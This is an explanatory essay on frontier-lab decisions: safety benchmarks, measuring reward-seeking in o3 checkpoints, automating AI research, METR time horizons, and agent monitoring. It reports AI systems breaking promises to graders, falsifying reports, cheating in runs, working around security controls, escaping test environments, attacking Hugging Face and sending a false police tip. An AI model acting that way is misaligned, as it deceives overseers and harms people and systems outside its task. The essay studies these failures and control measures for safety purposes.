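For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Several safety benchmarks therefore tracked general capability at least as closely as tests designed to measure it. Both benchmarks of human preference, which is what RLHF trains for, correlated highly with general capability. This fits the argument that people prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences makes models smarter. Ren and colleagues list this argument, though they are somewhat sceptical of intuitive arguments in general.

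The tests with negative correlations may be more useful to a research lead. More capable models knew more about ethics but were also more sycophantic, so a lab could not expect sycophancy to disappear as it trained larger models and would have to work on it directly. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may mostly measure capability while tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against assuming this without checking each test.

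The bias benchmark BBQ is an example of how a misleading measure gets into use. It has one set of questions whose answers are in the text and another set that leaves the answer open. Its creators included the first set as a comparison, and scores on that set had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported those scores as a measure of safety.

A safety gain can still be valuable when the correlation is high. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever the cause. But a lab would probably have got the same gain by training a more capable model, so the gain is a poor reason to call a project safety work. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good either, as the researchers point out, because a test that measured nothing would also have one.

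The study also compared different models with one another, whereas a research lead needs to know what one project does to one model, and the answers can differ. The Brier score, for example, measures how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across chat models, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so it mostly showed which models knew more. But Ren and colleagues note that in comparisons of techniques on a single model, the same score may isolate how well the model judges its own confidence.

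A lab can check its own safety projects for capability spillover by training two copies of a model with the same compute, one with the new technique and one without, and testing both for safety and general capability. If the technique makes the model less sycophantic and barely changes its other scores, there is little spillover. If safety and general capability both improve a lot, the lab should count the project as capability work too, and estimate how much sooner it will bring dangerous capabilities. The test won't capture indirect effects, such as a safer assistant attracting more customers and bringing in more money for training.

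### Whether a lab can predict what training will do

All these estimates assume that a lab can foresee what its training will produce. Pachocki describes OpenAI's largest training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company, and says there is no satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how models behave in situations their training did not cover. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) explains that the safety organisation now prioritises studying how trends in training shape models, because tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do".

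The proposal to widen RL training could affect reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does what its users want because the grader, the automated process that scores its attempts, rewards it, while another model may do the same things because users want them. The two models behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. They behave differently when the grader makes mistakes or when they are no longer supervised, and by then the lab may have been relying on a reward-seeking model for months.

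Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards a certain style of computer code and users who prefer the opposite style. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Then the researchers gave both copies ordinary coding tasks. If a model follows the grader, its style should change when the grader's supposed preference changes, even though this goes against what users supposedly want. The difference between the copies is the grader gap:

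grader gap = (how often the model uses the style when the grader prefers it and users don't) − (how often it uses the style when users prefer it and the grader doesn't)

The documents need to give the grader and the users opposing preferences because, in earlier trials where they described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else shared it. The researchers also preferred training on documents to putting the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test and act accordingly.

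They checked the method by training one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model sided most with the party it had learned to please. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tasks for reward. Its average grader gap was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

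The researchers then applied the method to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, which are copies saved at different stages of training, all from one RL run. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership. This suggests that the model had become more responsive to graders specifically, rather than to authority in general.

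The most striking result came from a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it could not finish its task without the tool. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% if they described one that rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that the gap also grew on a second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report.

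Over training, the model's honesty came to depend more on what it had learned about the grader. These figures do not show that the early checkpoint was more honest by default, because it broke its promise much more often before reading any of the documents than after reading either set.

Reward-seeking models are a serious problem for oversight. Such a model may do well on a safety test because it has inferred what the test rewards, so its score is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. Penalising the model for bad behaviour may only teach it what graders check for.

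However, the result comes from a single training run, and OpenAI had given these checkpoints no safety training. The tests covered only certain coding tasks and honesty scenarios, and the increase was stronger on some than on others. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that something about the invented documents favoured one party.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, published in December, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after its RL training, and found that RL did not make it more reward-seeking. Perhaps the effect appears only with more RL or in more capable models, but it may also depend on unpublished details of o3's training. A lab therefore can't assume its own training will have the same effect as o3's.

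### What varied training might favour

The o3 measurements show that reward-seeking grew during one run, but they don't isolate the cause. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during RL. It predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what the grader rewards.

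A simple calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose a lab can run 10,000 training attempts. If all of them use one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task and the general habit of working out what the grader wants can each earn reward up to 10,000 times. If the lab spreads the attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick has only 100 chances to earn reward while the general habit still has 10,000, so variety strengthens the habit relative to each trick.

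An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same hypothesis. In that model, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant by the end, even if it is very rare at the start. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research similarly suggests that training might favour a single goal that applies in every context, because patterns of thought that are useful in more situations may receive more reinforcement.

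But varied training also favours other general habits, such as careful reasoning, checking one's work and trying to understand what the user needs. A lab can't use a toy model to predict which habit will dominate in a real system. That may depend on how easily a model can learn each habit and how often the grader rewards the wrong one.

Flawed training tasks seem to increase the risk further. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four kinds of task with deliberate loopholes, such as a score that measures the wrong thing or a chance for the model to grade itself. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. A team that adds hundreds of new kinds of task in a hurry will probably add some loopholes too.

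The content of the tasks can also help. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used RL to train traits such as truthfulness, awareness of risk and willingness to accept correction, in realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields. Scores improved on most of more than 50 alignment benchmarks. Reward-seeking could explain part of the improvement, since a model that got better at pleasing graders would also score higher. Still, the result is a reason not to treat variety as harmful in itself.

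The research lead considering the proposal to widen RL training has a plausible warning about oversight but no reliable figure. Before approving the full run, the lead could fund two smaller runs with equal compute and equally well-checked tasks, one training only on code and the other on the wider mixture. Measuring the grader gap at several checkpoints of each run would test the prediction.

If reward-seeking appears only at large scale, though, the small runs could miss it and the full run could still go wrong. The lead would have to repeat the measurement during the full run and decide beforehand what result would pause it. An illustrative threshold is a gap of more than 30 percentage points on the broken-promise test. Nobody yet knows what size of gap is dangerous, so a lab would have to choose a cautious threshold and revise it as it learned how such models behave outside tests.

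## Deciding how far to automate AI research

Automating AI research could have broader effects than widening RL training, which changes some of a lab's later models. It could change how fast the lab does everything else, from designing models to building tools for monitoring agents. A small trial would reveal little about the danger, because the most worrying effects would build up over several generations of models.

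### The loop and its bottlenecks

The early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote in the 1960s that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". Labs are starting more modestly, with researchers handing parts of their work to the current model. This lets them run more experiments, some of which turn up improvements, such as a training method that needs less compute. The improvements go into the next model. If that model can do more of the research than its predecessor, the next round may go faster still.

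AI tools already do some of the work of building new AI models. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. An employee of a frontier company said at the workshop that he was using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning (RL) environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

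The loop speeds up only if the speed of research grows faster than its difficulty. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to build and makes research 1.5 times as fast. The next generation will take 8 months if it needs the same amount of work, but 16 months if it needs twice as much. In the second case, progress will slow down even though agents do more of the research. Toner and colleagues call the first outcome explosion and the second fizzle.

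Work that agents can't do may also hold everything back. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the overall gain when someone speeds up only part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the work that agents take over and *s* is how many times faster they do it. If agents take over 60% of the work and do it ten times as fast, research as a whole goes about 2.2 times as fast. Infinitely fast agents would only raise this to 2.5. To make research ten times as fast, a lab would have to automate more than 90% of it. People may keep finding new kinds of work that agents can't yet do, so research could move quickly while people remain central to it.

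Compute is one bottleneck. Agents might propose a thousand experiments when the lab has chips for fifty, and the agents also need chips to run. Time is another, because researchers often need the result of one experiment to design the next, and adding agents doesn't make a month-long training run finish sooner. A third bottleneck is judgement about which experiments are worth running, which AI researchers often call taste. Better judgement also eases the compute bottleneck, because the lab wastes less compute. An improvement in agents' research judgement might therefore matter more than a similar improvement in their coding.

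### What OpenAI's figures measure

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an "automated research intern" by that month. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system would still work under human supervision, but it would advance deep learning and alignment rather than complete tasks that others define.

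The company also reported that by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000.

An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running, so the first figure doesn't mean that the research staff quadrupled. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the 3.1 agent-workdays to 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, spread over agents that often run side by side. Eight hours spent on a dead end count the same as eight hours spent fixing an important bug. People also had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The dollar figures measure use too, and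 OpenAI could lower them by cutting its prices even if the work stayed the same.

Some of the evidence is closer to research output. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's compute also grew a lot over the same period, so agents may explain only part of the increase. Researchers also asked colleagues for technical help less often, and one team stopped holding office hours because agents had become so good at troubleshooting. This saves time, but nobody knows how much sooner the next model will arrive because of it.

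A better measure would be whether the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance has started to fall faster. OpenAI didn't publish this. It also set the intern goal, defined it and judged that it had been met. The company does warn that overall progress probably won't rise as fast as its usage figures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time.

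### Reasons to pursue it

Pachocki argues on competitive grounds that a lab must automate its research to stay at the frontier. Defence is a more urgent reason to automate. Pachocki believes there is now only a short time to use the best available models to make critical systems more secure, before attackers have agents that can break into almost anything. If defenders need better models to do this, faster research could help them.

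Automated researchers could also do much of the work of alignment research. Experienced alignment researchers are few and take years to train, whereas a lab with enough chips can start another hundred agents in an afternoon. This matters most if each generation of models brings new safety problems faster than people can study them.

Slower research can also do harm by delaying cures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, many people would die because of a year's delay, and someone who wants to slow down has to show that the delay would prevent something worse.

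These benefits don't oblige a lab to automate AI research as fast as it can. OpenAI writes that such benefits are reasons to develop useful automated research, but "do not mean that rapid RSI is necessarily an outcome we should pursue".

### Reasons to hold back

If automation speeds up AI research, people outside the labs have less time to test each generation of models and act on the results. Suppose an outside evaluator needs three months to test a new generation. Governments then have nine months to act on the findings before the next generation arrives if generations come a year apart, but only one month if they come four months apart. Toner and colleagues add that the gap between the models inside companies and those the public can see may widen, so outsiders might not notice an acceleration until it had produced something very powerful.

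People inside the lab may also lose track of the research. Agents' work would probably be harder for people to follow, and competition would leave staff less time to review it. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), a misaligned agent could take advantage of this to falsify the results of a safety experiment, put dangerous goals into the training data for the next model, or use chips meant for ordinary experiments to look for ways around its monitors. Anyone who stole such a system could also use it to build stronger ones without recruiting a team of researchers.

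The third worry is that automation could concentrate power. Pachocki warns that a few people operating a large computer could do what used to take thousands of experts. The first company to automate its research might pull so far ahead that neither rivals nor governments could restrain it.

People draw opposite conclusions from this worry. Semafor reports that in July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed calls to slow down, arguing that superintelligence shouldn't be "restricted to a few institutions". Spreading powerful models would weaken the leading company's position, but it would also give more people, including careless and malicious ones, systems that can improve themselves. Clymer and colleagues are unsure whether the benefit generally outweighs the risk. For models that could quickly gain the ability to cause extreme catastrophes, they favour caution until society can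 withstand an attack.

### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seven worked at frontier AI companies and four had done so before, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

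The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that faster AI progress would make every other AI risk worse. People in 17 interviews worried that institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Concentration of power came up in only six.

Many of the worried interviewees did not expect explosive growth. Technical doubts about it came up in 16 of the interviews, so at least 11 people voiced such doubts and still ranked automation among the worst risks. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

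Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be wrong, and that their managers encouraged them to discuss the subject. One academic said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being seen as "a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies attract believers and have investors to impress. Both explanations for the disagreement could be true, but they don't show which group is right about the technology.

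These numbers don't come from a random sample of the field. Of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited, those who accepted may have been unusually interested in the subject. Some were invited because they had published on self-improving AI or because another participant had suggested them.

Participants in the CSET workshop were similarly divided on whether progress would accelerate or level off, but they broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and that people should start preparing for it. Toner and colleagues also concluded that new evidence might not end the dispute. People who expect fast progress can say that better tools will soon fix an agent's failures, while people who expect slow progress can say that the tasks agents master were the easy ones. A lab that waits for the experts to agree before choosing its safeguards may therefore lose the chance to choose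 them.

Both groups met a year before OpenAI published its figures. Since then, more than 1,300 AI company employees have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signers included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to SmarterX's *OpenAI, Meta, Google and More Just Asked Washington to Slow AI Down*.

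The statement said that society "may need the option to buy time", as quoted in a CNN report carried by KQ2. It did not ask for an immediate slowdown, despite that headline. People could sign it whether they thought an explosion was unlikely or imminent. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further and compared the coming explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The statement is good evidence that concern is common among people who build these systems, including some of the most senior, but it doesn't show how many of them would accept a slower schedule at their own company.

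### Steering and slowing

Pachocki sees two main options for labs and wants them to combine both. They can strengthen alignment and monitoring as AI improves and find ways to keep people involved. They can also coordinate to slow down until they have enough confidence in those measures. Each option seems to depend on the other, since a slowdown achieves little if nobody uses the time for safety work, and safety work can't keep up if models become obsolete before the work on them is finished.

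Amodei publicly supported slowing down in September 2026, six days after Pachocki's essay. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

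Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now there is plenty to study, and he believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, so they could check its training processes as well as its finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Amodei stressed that pacing progress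 did not mean halting training.

Anthropic made the plan more specific on 30 November, announcing that it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Parekh writes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

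A 14-day wait per generation of Claude is very short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85 km/h. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level, and even then the waits would total only 12 weeks.

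The actual delay would be smaller still, because Anthropic can keep using its previous model in the meantime. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, 14 days of work with the old one would have taken a little over 9 days with the new one, so the wait would delay the company by less than 5 days. By the same calculation, a 90-day wait would delay it by 30 days, or about six months over six generations. That is well short of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for, although the delay would be longer if new models sped up research by more.

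One useful feature of the rule is that it restricts only capability research, so safety researchers could use the new model from the first day. Two weeks is a short head start, but the principle is sound, and a lab could make the head start longer. The lab would need to define capability research carefully, because it overlaps so much with safety research.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If careful work isn't enough for AI to turn out well, slowing down to allow for it won't be enough either.

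### Whether automation can be aimed at safety

Much of the case for automated research depends on agents being good at safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this on ten problems that researchers already know how to measure. The problems include deception, sycophancy, made-up facts, and vulnerability to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

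For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed a way to train the fault out of a small open model, and tried it for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's methods and scores and kept trying for up to 48 hours.

The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

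A model that improved from 60% to 80% on an honesty test would have closed half the gap to 100%. Each problem had three to five tests, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any value is zero. A method that improved a lot on two tests but not at all on a third therefore earned no credit. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they hid one test from the agents.

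The best-scoring methods beat the untrained model on the secret test for all ten problems, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also collected ideas for seven of the problems from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Chen and colleagues don't consider this comparison fair, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

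Monitors caught agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, and some hid a step that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues excluded these runs, but any cheating that went undetected would still be in the results.

Many alignment problems have no such score. For example, nobody has a reliable test for whether a model much smarter than its overseers is telling them everything it knows. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how research on such problems could fail even if the agents doing it aren't trying to sabotage it. They could produce a convincing argument that the next model is safe, containing an error that neither they nor the people checking it can find. The lab would then go ahead with more confidence than if it had no argument.

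To catch such errors, someone has to be able to tell good safety research from bad. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that models judged safety research proposals poorly. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 15 distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two participants thought the real difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones, and a PhD student pointed out that even experts with decades of experience struggle with this.

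For now, agents seem able to find good answers to safety questions when people have defined how to score the answers, but people still have to decide which questions are worth asking. One benchmark can't settle this, and agents may get better at judging research.

This may tilt automated research towards capabilities. A lab can easily measure whether a change makes training cheaper or helps a model finish more coding tasks, so agents can work on such goals continuously. Pachocki says that current methods already improve easily measured capabilities faster than others. If safety has fewer good measures, agents could bring dangerous capabilities forward by more months than safeguards, even in a lab that divides its compute evenly between the two. Alignment researchers could help correct this by spending more of their time building trustworthy tests for agents to work on.

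### From full pursuit to conditional steps

A lab could automate each research task as soon as its agents can handle it. It could also keep agents out of capability research altogether, though it would probably fall behind its rivals. Between these extremes, it could give agents more compute for safety problems that have good tests, adopt a waiting period long enough to matter, or expand what agents may do only when particular safeguards work.

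Clymer and colleagues offer a starting point for such conditions. Their proposals came out of a workshop with 20 experts, and the paper's authors include researchers from Chinese universities as well as Western safety organisations. They want two safeguards in place by the time agents automate most of a lab's research and engineering:

- staff thoroughly understand how the lab trains and tests its models and why it believes they are safe;
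- the lab can detect agents that seriously misuse compute, for example by starting a training run nobody authorised.

They want two more by the time agents can rapidly bring AI to catastrophic capabilities, with little human help and limited compute:

- the lab promptly tells its government about any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges from AI-accelerated research;
- security is strong enough to stop outsiders, employees and the models themselves from stealing critical software.

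The paper gives a practical test for the earlier of these deadlines. Agents automate most of the work once a lab would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. OpenAI's usage figures can't show whether it has reached that point, but its research managers could probably make a good guess. Clymer and colleagues also estimated that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. A lab that began in April 2025, when the paper came out, would have been ready in spring 2027 at the earliest.

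The authors describe their thresholds as communication tools, not triggers for action, so a lab would have to turn them into rules. Suppose its agents ask permission before starting any large experiment, and managers want to drop that requirement to save time. Before they do, the security team could hide 20 unauthorised training runs among the normal jobs, without telling the people or programs that monitor them. Researchers could also try to explain to a reviewer how the lab tested its latest model, without help from the agents that ran the tests. If the monitors miss a run or the researchers can't explain the tests, the agents keep asking permission, and the lab accepts slower research until its staff have fixed the problem.

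## Deciding how long agents should work without human steering

When a lab makes its agents ask permission before large experiments, it limits how long they can work alone. It faces the same choice for coding, office work and everything else agents do. The lab first decides how much compute to use for training models on long tasks, and then how often people must check on the trained agents. It could train agents for week-long projects and still have someone check on them every hour, though this would save less time than it had hoped.

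### How labs lengthen autonomous work

The most direct way to get agents to work longer without human steering is to make the tasks in RL training longer. For example, the model has to build a whole program, test it and repair what breaks, instead of fixing one bug. It is hard to score each of the thousands of steps in such an attempt, so developers may reward only the result, such as whether the finished program passes its tests. The model can then discover ways of working that its trainers never thought of, but a forbidden shortcut gets the same reward as honest work unless the grader notices it.

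Rewards of this kind suit work that a computer can check. Epoch AI notes that this makes programming and mathematics natural targets for RL, and that the recent acceleration it measured in those fields may not extend to other work.

Long tasks also require memory. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the software around it may save notes and summaries. If a summary leaves out an instruction, the agent may stop following it. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. So some of the work that lets agents run longer also makes them safer.

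Developers can also give agents more tools, such as a browser, company accounts and the ability to start other programs. An agent with more tools finishes more of its jobs but can do more damage. Finally, developers can build teams in which one agent divides a job among several others.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an agent six times on each task, checks for cheating, and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. One way to write the curve is:

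chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls. For an invented agent with a horizon of 4 hours and *k* = 1, the curve gives:

| Time the task takes a person | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 2 hours | 67% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 33% |
| 16 hours | 20% |

A manager who needs this agent to succeed four times out of five should give it one-hour tasks, even though its time horizon is four hours.

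The hours in a time horizon measure how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A time horizon also doesn't indicate how long agents can safely work unsupervised. An agent's success rate varies across tasks near its horizon, rather than being about 50% on each. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

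### The November 2026 results

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow tenfold in a year. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

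METR needed the new tasks because the old ones were nearly too easy to measure the latest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the earlier set took people eight hours or more, according to METR (2026), and the group warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites an estimate from the old set that put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

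The trend in time horizons seems more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to account for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contained a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people.

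Multiplying task length by the same amount doesn't always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A doubling of the time horizon today probably reflects a larger improvement than some of the early doublings did.

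METR's horizon also comes mainly from tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. These tasks require little background knowledge, so METR compares the people who attempt them to new hires or freelancers. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on work that is hard to score, but some of the results were poor. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

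Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark charts badly overstate what agents can do in real jobs. The best models of September 2026 have an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's measure, though this figure was extrapolated from other benchmark scores rather than measured by METR. Naam calculates that it is 133 times the horizon for real work inside OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes. Some real requests may be impossible to fulfil, which would lower the real-work figure however good the agent was. Still, a lab that relied on the benchmark alone to decide how long to leave its agents unattended would probably choose far too long.

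### How often people still step in

OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work are more direct evidence. Over six months of 2026, people had to step in on more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An automated classifier estimated each task's length and judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases with an uncertain outcome.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running finished models). A lab could let agents monitor training runs overnight while having people closely supervise their work on inference code.

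OpenAI's intervention figure counts both researchers who answered a question and those who stopped something dangerous, without distinguishing between them. But a person who steps in to help with a failing task usually has to read what the agent has done, and may notice that it broke a rule. As agents improve, people will have fewer reasons to read their work, so oversight could shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it.

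A person who reads only the final report also depends on the agent to describe its work honestly. Anthropic has published case studies of agents that altered records or hid a change to code.

### What persistence did at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company gave some staff a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs in a set of points can lie exactly one unit apart. When staff used it, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not caught.

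In one case, the model found a faster way to train a small language model for a public contest. OpenAI had told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and spent an hour getting past restrictions on outside access. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle.

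The model seems to have been trying to finish the job, and the result it published was useful. OpenAI closed the submission quickly but couldn't take the result back, because other contestants had already seen the method and built on it. One of them was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same contest.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security control blocked the attempt, the model worked around it. OpenAI points out that each step can look acceptable even if nobody would approve of where the steps lead. A control that judges one action at a time can miss the problem.

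Long runs also put agents in situations that short tests rarely include, such as half-finished work, broken tools and days of accumulated notes. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that tracks the whole run and can pause it and alert the user. When the company replayed some of the earlier situations, its new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and it judged everything they missed to be low severity. That is encouraging, but the replays covered only a few known failures and can't show how the monitor would handle a new kind.

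OpenAI argues that this experience supports giving a model to a few users first and watching closely, because no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour. This is reasonable as long as early mistakes stay small and somebody notices them in time.

### Agents that reached real systems

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, it shut down the service its training agents ran in because it had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The same agents had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused RL on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its security and monitoring.

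According to the account, there had been no serious evasion of safeguards since the long-running model returned to use several weeks earlier. That statement covered one model in limited use, so the attack doesn't necessarily contradict it. But the attack shows that close monitoring in one part of a lab offers little assurance about the rest.

Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that guards against such failures by checking for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test. It blocks the action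 before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person.

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

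In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so restricting only the most capable agents would not have prevented this.

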